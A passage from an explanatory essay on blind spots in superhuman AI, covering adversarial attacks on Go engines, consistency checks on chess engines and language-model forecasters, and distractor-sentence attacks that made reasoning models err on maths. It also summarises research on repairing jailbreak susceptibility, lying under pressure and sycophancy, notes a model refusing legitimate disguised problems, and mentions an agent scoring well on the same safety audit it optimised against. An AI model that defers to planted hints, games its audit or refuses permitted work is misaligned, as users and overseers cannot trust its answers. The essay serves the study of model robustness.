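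When the attacking model could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts, a much better result for the defender than any in Go. But the attacking model had trained against versions up to GPT-5.5, so this was not equivalent to training a new attacker against the finished model, which is how each defence in Go was defeated. In tests that let attackers adapt, language models trained on limited collections of attacks have generally remained vulnerable to new ones. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

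Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence about unseen variants in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in open language models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included giving in to jailbreaks, lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and built on whatever scored best on three to five benchmarks.

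The scoring rule was well suited to preventing narrow fixes. For each benchmark, with scores running from 0 to 1, it measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 53%. KataGo's training has no such rule, so the network could neglect rings with almost no penalty.

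The agents' top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. They mostly held in conversations of up to five turns with an automated auditor that tries to provoke the fault. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This fits the Go results, where the victims practised against one narrow family of attacks at a time, and suggests that the variety of examples matters a lot.

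So these fixes made the faults less common on unseen variants but did not eliminate them. The auditor tries to provoke failures but, unlike the Go attackers, it had not trained against the repaired models it tested. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. In a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, but the agent had been optimising for that same audit.

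Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on tasks people find hard to check may contain systematic errors that neither people nor the agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks, and point out that an agent has nothing to improve against when a fault has no benchmark. The weakness behind the gift attack had no benchmark until late 2023. KataGo's developers could train against the attack within months, but only after an attacker had found it and the final score had shown that KataGo had lost.

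## Why errors can be proved in board games and seldom elsewhere

A final score settles such questions because Go's rules define exactly which moves are legal and who has won. Board games also allow other kinds of proof. Anyone can replay a position with a different move and see what happens. Some changes to a position, such as rotating a Go board, can't affect who should win, so an engine that changes its evaluation afterwards is wrong about at least one version. For small games and some endgames, a computer can work out perfect play and check every move against it.

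Most work that people want from AI has few of these features. If a company follows a model's advice and loses money, nobody can replay the year with different advice, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the advice was bad or just unlucky.

### Measuring engines against perfect play

Even in games, the result alone is a poor guide to where the mistakes were. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on two games small enough for an exact solver, a program that works out the result of any position under perfect play. One was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In an annotated game, the first player could have forced a win by starting in the centre column. It chose a column that gave its opponent a forced win, but still won because the opponent, a copy of itself, also made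 mistakes. Over 60 games, players won from 117 of the 814 positions that were lost for them according to the solver. An engine that learns from results would rate those positions higher because of those wins.

The other game was Chomp. Players take turns removing a square from a grid, together with every square below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. In the annotated games on square boards, the agents played this way. The method fails on a board one column wider, because the row and column are no longer equal. On boards of 9 by 10 and 10 by 11, the agents went wrong on the first move of every game. When they had a winning move, they chose one 61%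 of the time on the smaller board and 47% on the larger.

Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training, and the new 10-by-11 agent played all 60 of its games from the normal starting position flawlessly. But it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions produced by random moves. Without the solver, its record in the 60 games would have looked like mastery of Chomp. But these agents learned from only 7,000 games each, and Kong and colleagues warn against generalising from two small games.

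In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested a superhuman engine. No exact solver can handle an ordinary Go position, so they used endgame puzzles in which stones that nobody can capture divide the board into small separate areas, which a solver can evaluate individually and then combine. In 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, White can win by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's stronger network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and 74% with 100 visits. With much more search, its success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, nearly all the visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move, and KataGo never put White's chance of winning above 40%.

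KataGo also played matches against the solver, starting from easier positions that it could win. With 500 visits per move, it won 90.8% of the time. These results prove that KataGo's endgame play is imperfect, but the mistakes are less serious than the ring error. Half a point decides each puzzle, and Husna and Müller did not test human players, who might well have done worse.

Experts had assumed that the two top programs for Awari, a traditional game played with seeds, were almost perfect. Romein and Bal's 2002 solution of the game showed that the programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Nobody could prove these errors until the game was solved.

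### Finding errors without an answer key

No solver exists for chess as a whole or for forecasts of events decades away. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) therefore looks for sets of answers that can't all be right. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Each consistency check uses a rule about how the true answers to related questions must relate to each other. A model that breaks the rule has made an error somewhere, even if nobody knows the true answers.

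Their main chess test used Leela Chess Zero, set to search 400 positions per evaluation, which is still enough for superhuman play. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation. Playing the engine's recommended move should not change it either, apart from a tiny change as the game gets shorter. Swapping the two sides' positions should make no difference to the player whose turn it is. If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should also make no difference.

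The last check needed positions without pawns, which rarely occur in master games, so it used artificial ones with eight pieces. The other checks used middle-game positions from master games.

| Check on Leela | Positions | Evaluations differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
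| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some would lose a game. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0% because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Eight times as much search made contradictions over recommended moves 3 to 6.6 times rarer. Fluri and colleagues found severe contradictions more often than random sampling did by using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest contradictions, combines them and alters them slightly. At 1,600 search nodes, 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions the algorithm examined produced a contradiction of over 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random positions. It found fewer small contradictions than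 random sampling did.

Stockfish, a chess engine with a different search method, also gave contradictory evaluations. So did a version of Stockfish that evaluated positions using rules written by human experts instead of a neural network. When the two versions searched the same number of positions, the handwritten one was about as inconsistent as the neural one, or more so. A contradiction in an engine's evaluations is therefore not by itself evidence of a weakness in deep learning, because any program that approximates the value of a position can produce one.

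### Forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting. They asked about events and their opposites, reworded the same question, and asked for estimates of quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in successive years. Finally, they checked the forecasts against Bayes' rule. For two events A and B, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A must equal the probability of B multiplied by the probability of A given B, because both products are the probability that both events happen.

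| Check on forecasts | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong contradictions | GPT-4, strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A contradiction counted as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale for the Bayes' rule check takes a square root, so GPT-4's poor result there is less striking than it looks. On that check, a contradiction is strong if the two products that should be equal differ by more than about 0.04. For an event and its opposite, the probabilities have to total less than 80% or more than 120%. Random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the strong contradictions that appeared when questions were reworded. Both models are now old, and neither was a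 superhuman forecaster.

One of the two legal tests used a model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed the prediction. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of "no violation", but only 7% of its predictions of a violation. In the other test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, whose criminal records the researchers then made better or worse. In 78 cases, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

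The proof is slightly weaker for legal cases than for chess. Rotating a chessboard without pawns certainly leaves the game unchanged, but somebody has to judge whether two descriptions of a legal case mean the same thing. Fluri and colleagues checked the rewordings by hand and accept that they may have missed some that changed the meaning.

### How much a gambler could win

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put ten such rules on a common scale by treating a model's probabilities as betting odds. They measured how much a gambler could be sure of winning from a model that contradicts itself. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

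−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. For probabilities of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the profit is nearly six times as large, because small differences matter more near certainty. By this standard o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the tests with an event and its opposite.

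Models that contradicted themselves more tended to forecast worse. The correlation between total contradictions and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. But some checks were poor predictors. For the check comparing forecasts for an event and its opposite, the correlation was as high as 0.67 on one set of questions and as low as −0.36 on the other.

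Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns and calculated the largest profit that any combination of bets could guarantee. One model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the range that combines them. At prices set by those probabilities, a gambler who buys a bet that pays a dollar on each part and sells one on the whole makes about 3.3 cents whatever the stock does. The average guaranteed profit from the least consistent model was about 100 times that from the most consistent. The models differed far less in accuracy, although they ranked in nearly the same order on both measures. Irrelevant details in the question could make a model's contradictions ten times as large.

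*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) provides some contrary evidence, since most of the models it tested did very well on two simple consistency checks. One checked that a model didn't rate bitcoin as more likely to finish above $220,000 than above $200,000. But the outcomes in that test belonged to a single forecasting event, which may have made it easier to keep the probabilities consistent. Andrews and Sarkar normally asked each question in a separate session, as happens when different users consult the same model.

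### What a contradiction leaves open

A contradiction proves that an error exists but not where it is. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Raising the first probability to 50% or lowering the second to 40% would remove the contradiction, but either change might replace a good forecast with a bad one. To choose between them, somebody has to look at the evidence and reasoning behind each probability.

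Consistent answers can also all be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is never inconsistent. A model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of logical reasoning, where a model counts as inconsistent only if its probabilities of affirming a conclusion and its negation add to more than 100%. A model that affirms the conclusion 20% of the time and its negation 10% of the time passes, whichever is true.

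Some of the checks would probably also miss KataGo's ring error. The engine misevaluates rings both in the corner and on the side of the board, so it is likely to give a rotated ring the same wrong evaluation. Following its recommended moves would expose the error, but only when it is too late to save the stones. The most dangerous blind spots may be stable errors like this one, while these checks are best at finding unstable evaluations.

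Training a model to pass the checks is not a reliable remedy. Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts so that related answers agreed. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted rules, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Earlier, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those over rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training on the actual outcomes of events looks more promising. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that when Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way, its contradictions decreased although the training did not target them. But outcomes are missing in the cases where consistency checks would be most useful, including the supervision of models more capable than their overseers.

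### The selection argument

Nearly all the well-documented blind spots in superhuman systems come from games, possibly because errors are harder to prove elsewhere. Suppose that a Go engine and a model that interprets contracts have ten blind spots each, and that researchers have a 50% chance of proving each one in the engine but only a 1% chance in the contract model. They can expect to find five in the engine, and there is a 90% chance that they find none in the contract model. If they find none, comparing the two lists would wrongly suggest that the problem is peculiar to Go.

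The reply is that this explains why evidence is missing but isn't evidence of blind spots. Suppose somebody thinks the contract model is equally likely to have ten blind spots or none, and then learns that researchers have found none. With the same 1% chance of detection, the probability of ten blind spots should fall from 50% to about 47%. Finding none is little reassurance, but it shouldn't make anyone more confident that blind spots exist. Anyone who is confident that they do needs another reason, such as evidence that the contract model shares the cause of the engine's errors.

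Sceptics therefore can't treat the lack of proven blind spots in, say, legal reasoning as a good sign, nor can their opponents cite the difficulty of finding them as support for their view.

The argument's premise is also too strong if it means that errors are visible only where someone can prove them. People notice many of a language model's failures without formal proof, for example when a program it wrote crashes. The argument still implies that known blind spots should be more common in fields where errors are easier to demonstrate. Errors in programming are harder to demonstrate than errors in Go but easier than errors in contract law. The same is true of weather and protein models, whose predictions researchers can compare with measurements.

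### When the model is better than the answer key

Outside games, benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with answer keys, can show that a model contradicts the key, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose the key to 1,000 questions contains 50 errors, and a model answers those 50 questions correctly but gets 20 others wrong. The model and the key disagree on 70 questions, and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A person who can't solve the problems can't tell which disagreements are the model's fault, so they could easily mistake a real blind spot among the 20 for an error in the key.

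Errors in benchmarks have made this a practical problem. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts for the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version, released in June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge whether a model has fixed real software faults. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems, about one in six of the whole benchmark, could make a good model look worse than it is.

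Checking the problems that models fail is an efficient way to find tests that wrongly reject correct programs. It is much less likely to find tests that accept wrong programs, because those cases count as successes and nobody has an obvious reason to check them. A model's blind spot could go unnoticed in those cases.

Forecasting questions eventually get undisputed answers, but researchers who don't want to wait often ask models about events that have already happened. Paleka et al. (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the forecast date can leak into these tests in many ways, so a high score may partly reflect knowledge of the outcome.

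Formally checked proofs are the main exception. A proof checker such as Lean doesn't need an expert's answer, so it can be far less capable than the model whose proofs it checks, just as a program can declare the winner of a chess game without being able to play well. A model's failure to prove a statement does not make the statement false. But if a model confidently calls a formal statement false and someone else produces a checked proof of it, the proof establishes the model's error as conclusively as a loss does in Go.

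## Whether weaker attackers find failures in stronger language models

When a Go engine loses a game, the loss proves that the engine made an error and shows the attacker that its method worked. The cyclic attacker plays at a beginner's level, so it depended heavily on this signal. It could also play a fixed version of KataGo as many times as its computing resources allowed, and it had access to the output of KataGo's network.

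An attacker has some of these advantages against a language model in use. The model's parameters usually stay fixed between updates, but the company that runs it can change the model or add a filter after noticing an attack. Trials are cheap. A million at one cent each would cost $10,000, although the company might close the account long before then. Users see the model's answers, but usually not the probabilities behind them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can attack a copy that doesn't change, run as many trials as they like and see all its outputs, including the probabilities. They can also practise on it before attacking a closed model.

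It is harder for an attacker to tell when an attack has succeeded against a language model than against a Go engine. The attacker has to find an input that makes the model fail, recognise the failure, and be able to repeat it. In Go, the score shows whether the attack worked. Checking an answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution is nearly as easy, but someone who asks for advice about a contract may not know enough law to see that the advice is wrong.

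### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for text that would make DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, get mathematics problems wrong. R1 was slow and expensive to query, so they searched for attacks on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper and weaker model from the same family. OpenAI's GPT-4o added words before or after a problem, V3 answered it, and a judge model compared the answer with the correct one. If V3 was right, GPT-4o revised the added text and tried again, up to 20 times.

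The researchers started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong before any alteration. The attack succeeded on 574 of the remaining 1,618, or 35%. R1 got about 114 of those 574 altered problems wrong, a transfer rate of about 20%.

Both rates probably overstate the effect of the added text. If V3 gets a problem wrong 2% of the time by chance, it has about a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 tries. R1 might also have missed some of the 574 problems in their original form. Some of GPT-4o's changes also altered what the problem meant. When the researchers checked R1's 114 failures by hand, only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1 was wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine errors, or about 10% of the 574. A Go attacker can't alter the problem in this way because it can only make legal moves.

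Rajeev and colleagues then chose three sentences that could follow any problem and added them to 225 problems. The table compares each model's resulting error rate with its usual rate. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's answers.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
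| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

According to the paper's abstract, the sentence about cats more than doubles a model's chance of error, but in these results it made no difference to R1. The threefold increase in the last row, from 1.5% to 4.5%, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If 1.5% is R1's error rate on a single attempt, three attempts with nothing added could produce at least one error up to 4.4% of the time. The results for single sentences don't have this flaw, but 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four, so a doubling adds only three or four errors.

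The most effective sentence against R1, the question about 175, was also the one that came closest to being relevant. R1 correctly gave the length of a triangle's side as 61 in one problem. After the researchers added the question, R1 wrote about seven times as much, ran into contradictions, and answered 175 because the problem had suggested it. A student might also take such a question as a hint from the teacher. This failure looks more like excessive deference to the user than like KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

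The sentences also made responses longer. R1 wrote at least twice as much in 16.2% of cases, and OpenAI's o1 did so in 9.9%. An attacker who wants to waste a company's computing power can measure the increase in length without knowing any mathematics.

### Irrelevant text and newer models

There appears to be no published repetition of this experiment, with the same sentences, on the leading models of 2026. The closest is probably a study by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, who put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words in front of benchmark questions. They asked each question 20 times without the invented words and 20 times with them, using ten different passages. For question i, let

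Δᵢ = accuracy with the added text − accuracy without it.

The average of Δᵢ shows whether the text helps or harms overall. The average size of Δᵢ, ignoring its sign, shows how much individual results change. Suppose one of ten questions loses 50 percentage points, another gains 50, and the other eight stay the same. The average change is zero, but the average size is 10 points.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the average loss on the tenth of questions with the largest losses. Picking the worst tenth would show a loss even if the text had no effect, so they estimated the loss due to chance and subtracted it. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, for models that answered without reasoning first.

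| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change, in points | Loss on the worst tenth, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 47.3 |

Average accuracy therefore hides large losses on particular questions, much as KataGo's rating hides its weakness with rings. But different models failed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between pairs of models in the changes on each question was 0.00, and the tenth of questions where each model lost the most overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. Someone who used this method on a weaker model would learn almost nothing about which questions a stronger one would get wrong.

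This result is consistent with the transfer from V3 to R1, because those two models are closely related and GPT-4o had selected text that misled V3, while Zhang and colleagues used random words. It suggests that the transfer depended on the hints and on the models' similarity, and that irrelevant text alone is a poor way to attack a model without access to it.

Access to the model helps an attacker identify vulnerable questions. For GPT-5.4, the effects of different kinds of irrelevant text, such as web pages and invented words, had a correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro, so some questions were vulnerable to several kinds. Added text also tended to have a larger effect on questions that a model already answered inconsistently, although this association was modest. An attacker can find such questions by asking each one several times, without knowing the correct answers. But inconsistency did not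 predict whether the added text would make the model's answers better or worse.

Even a little reasoning greatly reduced these effects in GPT-5.4, though raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce the losses on the worst tenth. Other evidence suggests that leading models cope well with distractions when they can reason. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as by reversing the words or alternating them with those of another problem, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, but some open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised problems, which is a failure anyone can recognise.

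More capable models are not always harder to distract. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the best models on clean questions, was still notably vulnerable to distracting material, while some weaker models were less affected. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which added irrelevant rules to logic puzzles, a 9-billion-parameter model still answered every puzzle correctly with 128 extra rules, while a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 extra rules.

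### Simple questions that leading models fail

People can also attack a model by writing questions that they find easy and expect it to get wrong. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 of these. In one, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model must choose between walking and sailing there. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. A model that recommends walking has applied a rule that works for most short journeys, just as KataGo applies rules of thumb that work in most games.

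The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. These scores are weak evidence of how often models fail at ordinary common sense, because Tang built the questions around known types of failure. Tang did not formally test people either, so the claim that any adult would find the questions easy is plausible but unproven.

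The study also measured consistency, which matters to an attacker who wants to repeat a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking answered 74% of the questions correctly in every run, so about 6% of its answers were correct answers to questions it got wrong in another run. Every model got the same three questions wrong in every run. Tang describes ten runs per question but also reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. The published scores for groups of five questions fit three runs, not ten. Three failures in a row are decent evidence that a failure is repeatable, but much weaker evidence than ten.

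*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested reasoning models on trivial versions of well-known puzzles. The models still failed some of them, and making a task easier did not necessarily improve their results. Like the boat question, these versions resemble something common in the training text but have different answers.

Such questions may be getting harder to write. SimpleBench contains over 200 trick questions and problems about space, time and social situations, which its creators designed to be easier for people than for models. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that people scored 83.7% and the best model, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. The human score comes from only nine people, who, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, answered only some of the questions, so the 1.8-point gap is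 too small to show that people are still ahead.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that a useful test question is one that current models get wrong, that has a definite answer, and that a person can write with reasonable effort. As models improve, finding questions they get wrong increasingly requires problems at the limits of expert knowledge, which few people can write. Blind spots are an exception because the questions that expose them can be easy, though it is hard to guess which easy question a strong model will get wrong. A novice can understand a ring attack on KataGo, and anyone can see why the boat has to go to the dock.

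### When the attacker can't judge the answer

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on language models become much less successful once the target is more capable than the attacker. The Go result, where a beginner-level program beat a superhuman engine, doesn't contradict this, because the program was weak only at ordinary Go. It had spent about a million games learning to beat that one opponent and had become extremely skilled at it. General ability may matter most when an attacker has few trials and must reason out what will work, while an attacker with a reliable score and a target that doesn't change can replace much of that reasoning with practice.

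Without a reliable score, practice is less useful. R1's answer to the triangle problem, 175, is an intermediate case, because the answer is easier to check than to find. By a standard theorem, the side's length multiplied by the length of one part of it must equal 2,013. Both lengths must be whole numbers, and 175 does not divide 2,013, so someone who knows the theorem can reject R1's answer in seconds. Without the theorem, a person may find 175 as convincing as the correct answer, 61.

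An attacker who can't check answers can still look for contradictions. If a question has only one right answer and the model changes its answer when the attacker adds irrelevant words, the model was wrong at least once. But the attacker doesn't know which answer was wrong, so can't tell whether the added words made the answer worse. This method also misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, which only someone who already knows the right answer will notice.

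Using another model as the judge helps only if the judge rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a strong model gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a weaker judge spots 90% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the correct answers. The judge reports 116 failures, made up of 18 real errors and 98 false alarms, so fewer than one in six of the attacker's apparent successes are real. If the attacker learns from these reports, it is rewarded mostly for confusing the judge. Asking the same questions again may not help, because a judge that misunderstands a correct answer once will probably do so again.

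## Whether blind spots appear when nobody is looking for them

A failure that appears only after a long, deliberate search may never affect most users, because they aren't trying to make the system fail. It mainly threatens systems that have opponents, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and chatbots whose users want forbidden information. A failure that turns up in ordinary use threatens everyone who relies on the system. Go engines have had both kinds of weakness.

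### How the weaknesses in Go engines came to light

| Weakness | Who found it | How often it matters in ordinary games |
|---|---|---|
| Misread ladders | Players and developers, in normal use | Often, in some engines |
| "Flying dagger" opening | Players and developers, in normal use | When the opening comes up |
| Passing too early | A trained attacker | Hardly ever under human rules |
| Rings | A trained attacker | Probably in under one game in 1,000 |
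| Further kinds of ring position | Online players and later attackers | More rarely still |
| Gift of two stones | A trained attacker | Very rarely |

Ladders are so common in Go that people noticed engines misreading them without needing an attacking program. Some engines tried to escape ladders that worked and started others that didn't. KataGo's developers dealt with this by giving the network an input that marks stones a ladder can capture. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo said that targeted fixes had also stopped the flying dagger from consistently beating the top engines.

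The passing error apparently went unnoticed for about three years. It does no harm under human rules, and few people play against the network without search.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* explains why the remaining weaknesses were likely to be obscure. Self-play tends to find the easy failures and train the engine out of them, so the ones left in a strong engine are mostly those that ordinary play seldom punishes. Pretraining doesn't set a language model against an opponent that exploits its mistakes, so more of its failures should show up in normal use. Self-play can also leave a common weakness in place if the concept is hard for the network to learn, as the ladder problem shows.

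People must have played many games with large rings before anyone noticed that flaw. But an opponent who doesn't know about it may never attack the ring, and then KataGo wins. Anyone reviewing the game would see the engine's 99% estimate and probably trust it.

The first discovery of the attack took a trained attacker and a lot of computing power, but once it was public, hobbyists who knew what to look for could find more examples. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on an online Go server's forum, one player reduced the attack to a short recipe. Getting KataGo to build the ring was harder. One player got it to abandon a large group but still lost the game. Eventually someone posted a win against a bot limited to 50 playouts (simulated continuations) per move, which is a light setting. Tseng and colleagues report that online players also found new kinds of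 ring position, which KataGo's developers added to its training.

### Two champions in 2026

Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo in July 2026 is weak evidence that a strong player can run into an engine's weaknesses without an exploit, because he received a two-stone handicap worth roughly 18 points. Shin, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and, according to The Korea Times, won the third by 11.5. After subtracting the handicap, KataGo outplayed him by about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third.

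He seems to have won by playing soundly. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, published before the match, he put his chances below 10% if the game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70% if he could reach the endgame. He said that people could lure engines into mistakes in AlphaGo's day, but "now you have to meet it with skill". Korea JoongAng Daily reported that in the second game he followed a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error. At move 102 he departed from his plan, cut a large white group in two, and won the fight that followed. None of the press accounts mentions a ring or any other known exploit.

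The match suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human is smaller than many people thought, since some analysts had expected Shin might need six stones. But the match was only three games long, and a player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win it 22% of the time. Shin also said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

The match is even weaker evidence about blind spots. Even if KataGo blundered badly in half its games against players like Shin, it would still have a one-in-eight chance of getting through three games without a blunder. It is more informative to compare Shin with Pelrine, an amateur who used the ring attack to beat a KataGo-based bot after giving it nine stones. Shin, the world's best player, needed to receive two. The bots and settings differed, so the gap between these handicaps isn't a precise measurement, but it shows that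 an exploit can be worth much more than skill.

In August, Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the top engines by pretending to be stupid. iFeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded post on the Chinese news site, summarises his explanation that people had set very weak programs against strong ones, then found that a human could win by copying the weak programs' messy style, even after giving the engine nine stones.

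The post is almost certainly a loose description of the ring attack. If so, it isn't an independent discovery. It also includes no games that would show whether the method beats current engines. "Playing badly" is misleading too, because random moves stop working against KataGo once it searches even a little, while the ring attack works because its odd-looking stones are in the right places.

Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug. Nobody has tested that claim, although several related engines misjudge rings. His failure to find the bug is better evidence than the claim, because he was among the best players in the world and had every reason to look for a weakness in AlphaGo.

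Lee Sedol found a weakness in AlphaGo during a game, without a computer's help. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that in April 2026 he described the winning move in his one victory as a trick he tried because he could hardly win by normal means. AlphaGo was far weaker than today's engines, but his win shows that a motivated opponent may be able to expose a failure without a research project.

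### Rare failures over many uses

A system with no opponents may still fail just because people use it so much. If each use independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, that chance is 63% after a million uses and 95% after three million. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that language models answer billions of queries a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, each billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures.

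Small tests provide little evidence about failure rates this low. If a model passes all 1,000 of its tests, its true failure rate could still be thousands of times higher than one in a million, because a model that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing them all.

The formula also assumes that p is constant and that failures are independent, which describes blind spots poorly. A question that exposes a blind spot will usually expose it every time, and people tend to ask the same questions in the same week. A system might go months without a failure, then fail thousands of times in a day because a news story led many people to ask about the same subject.

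### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They used the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. A model that refuses a harmful request 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in a small test, but the request has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, meaning the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds is

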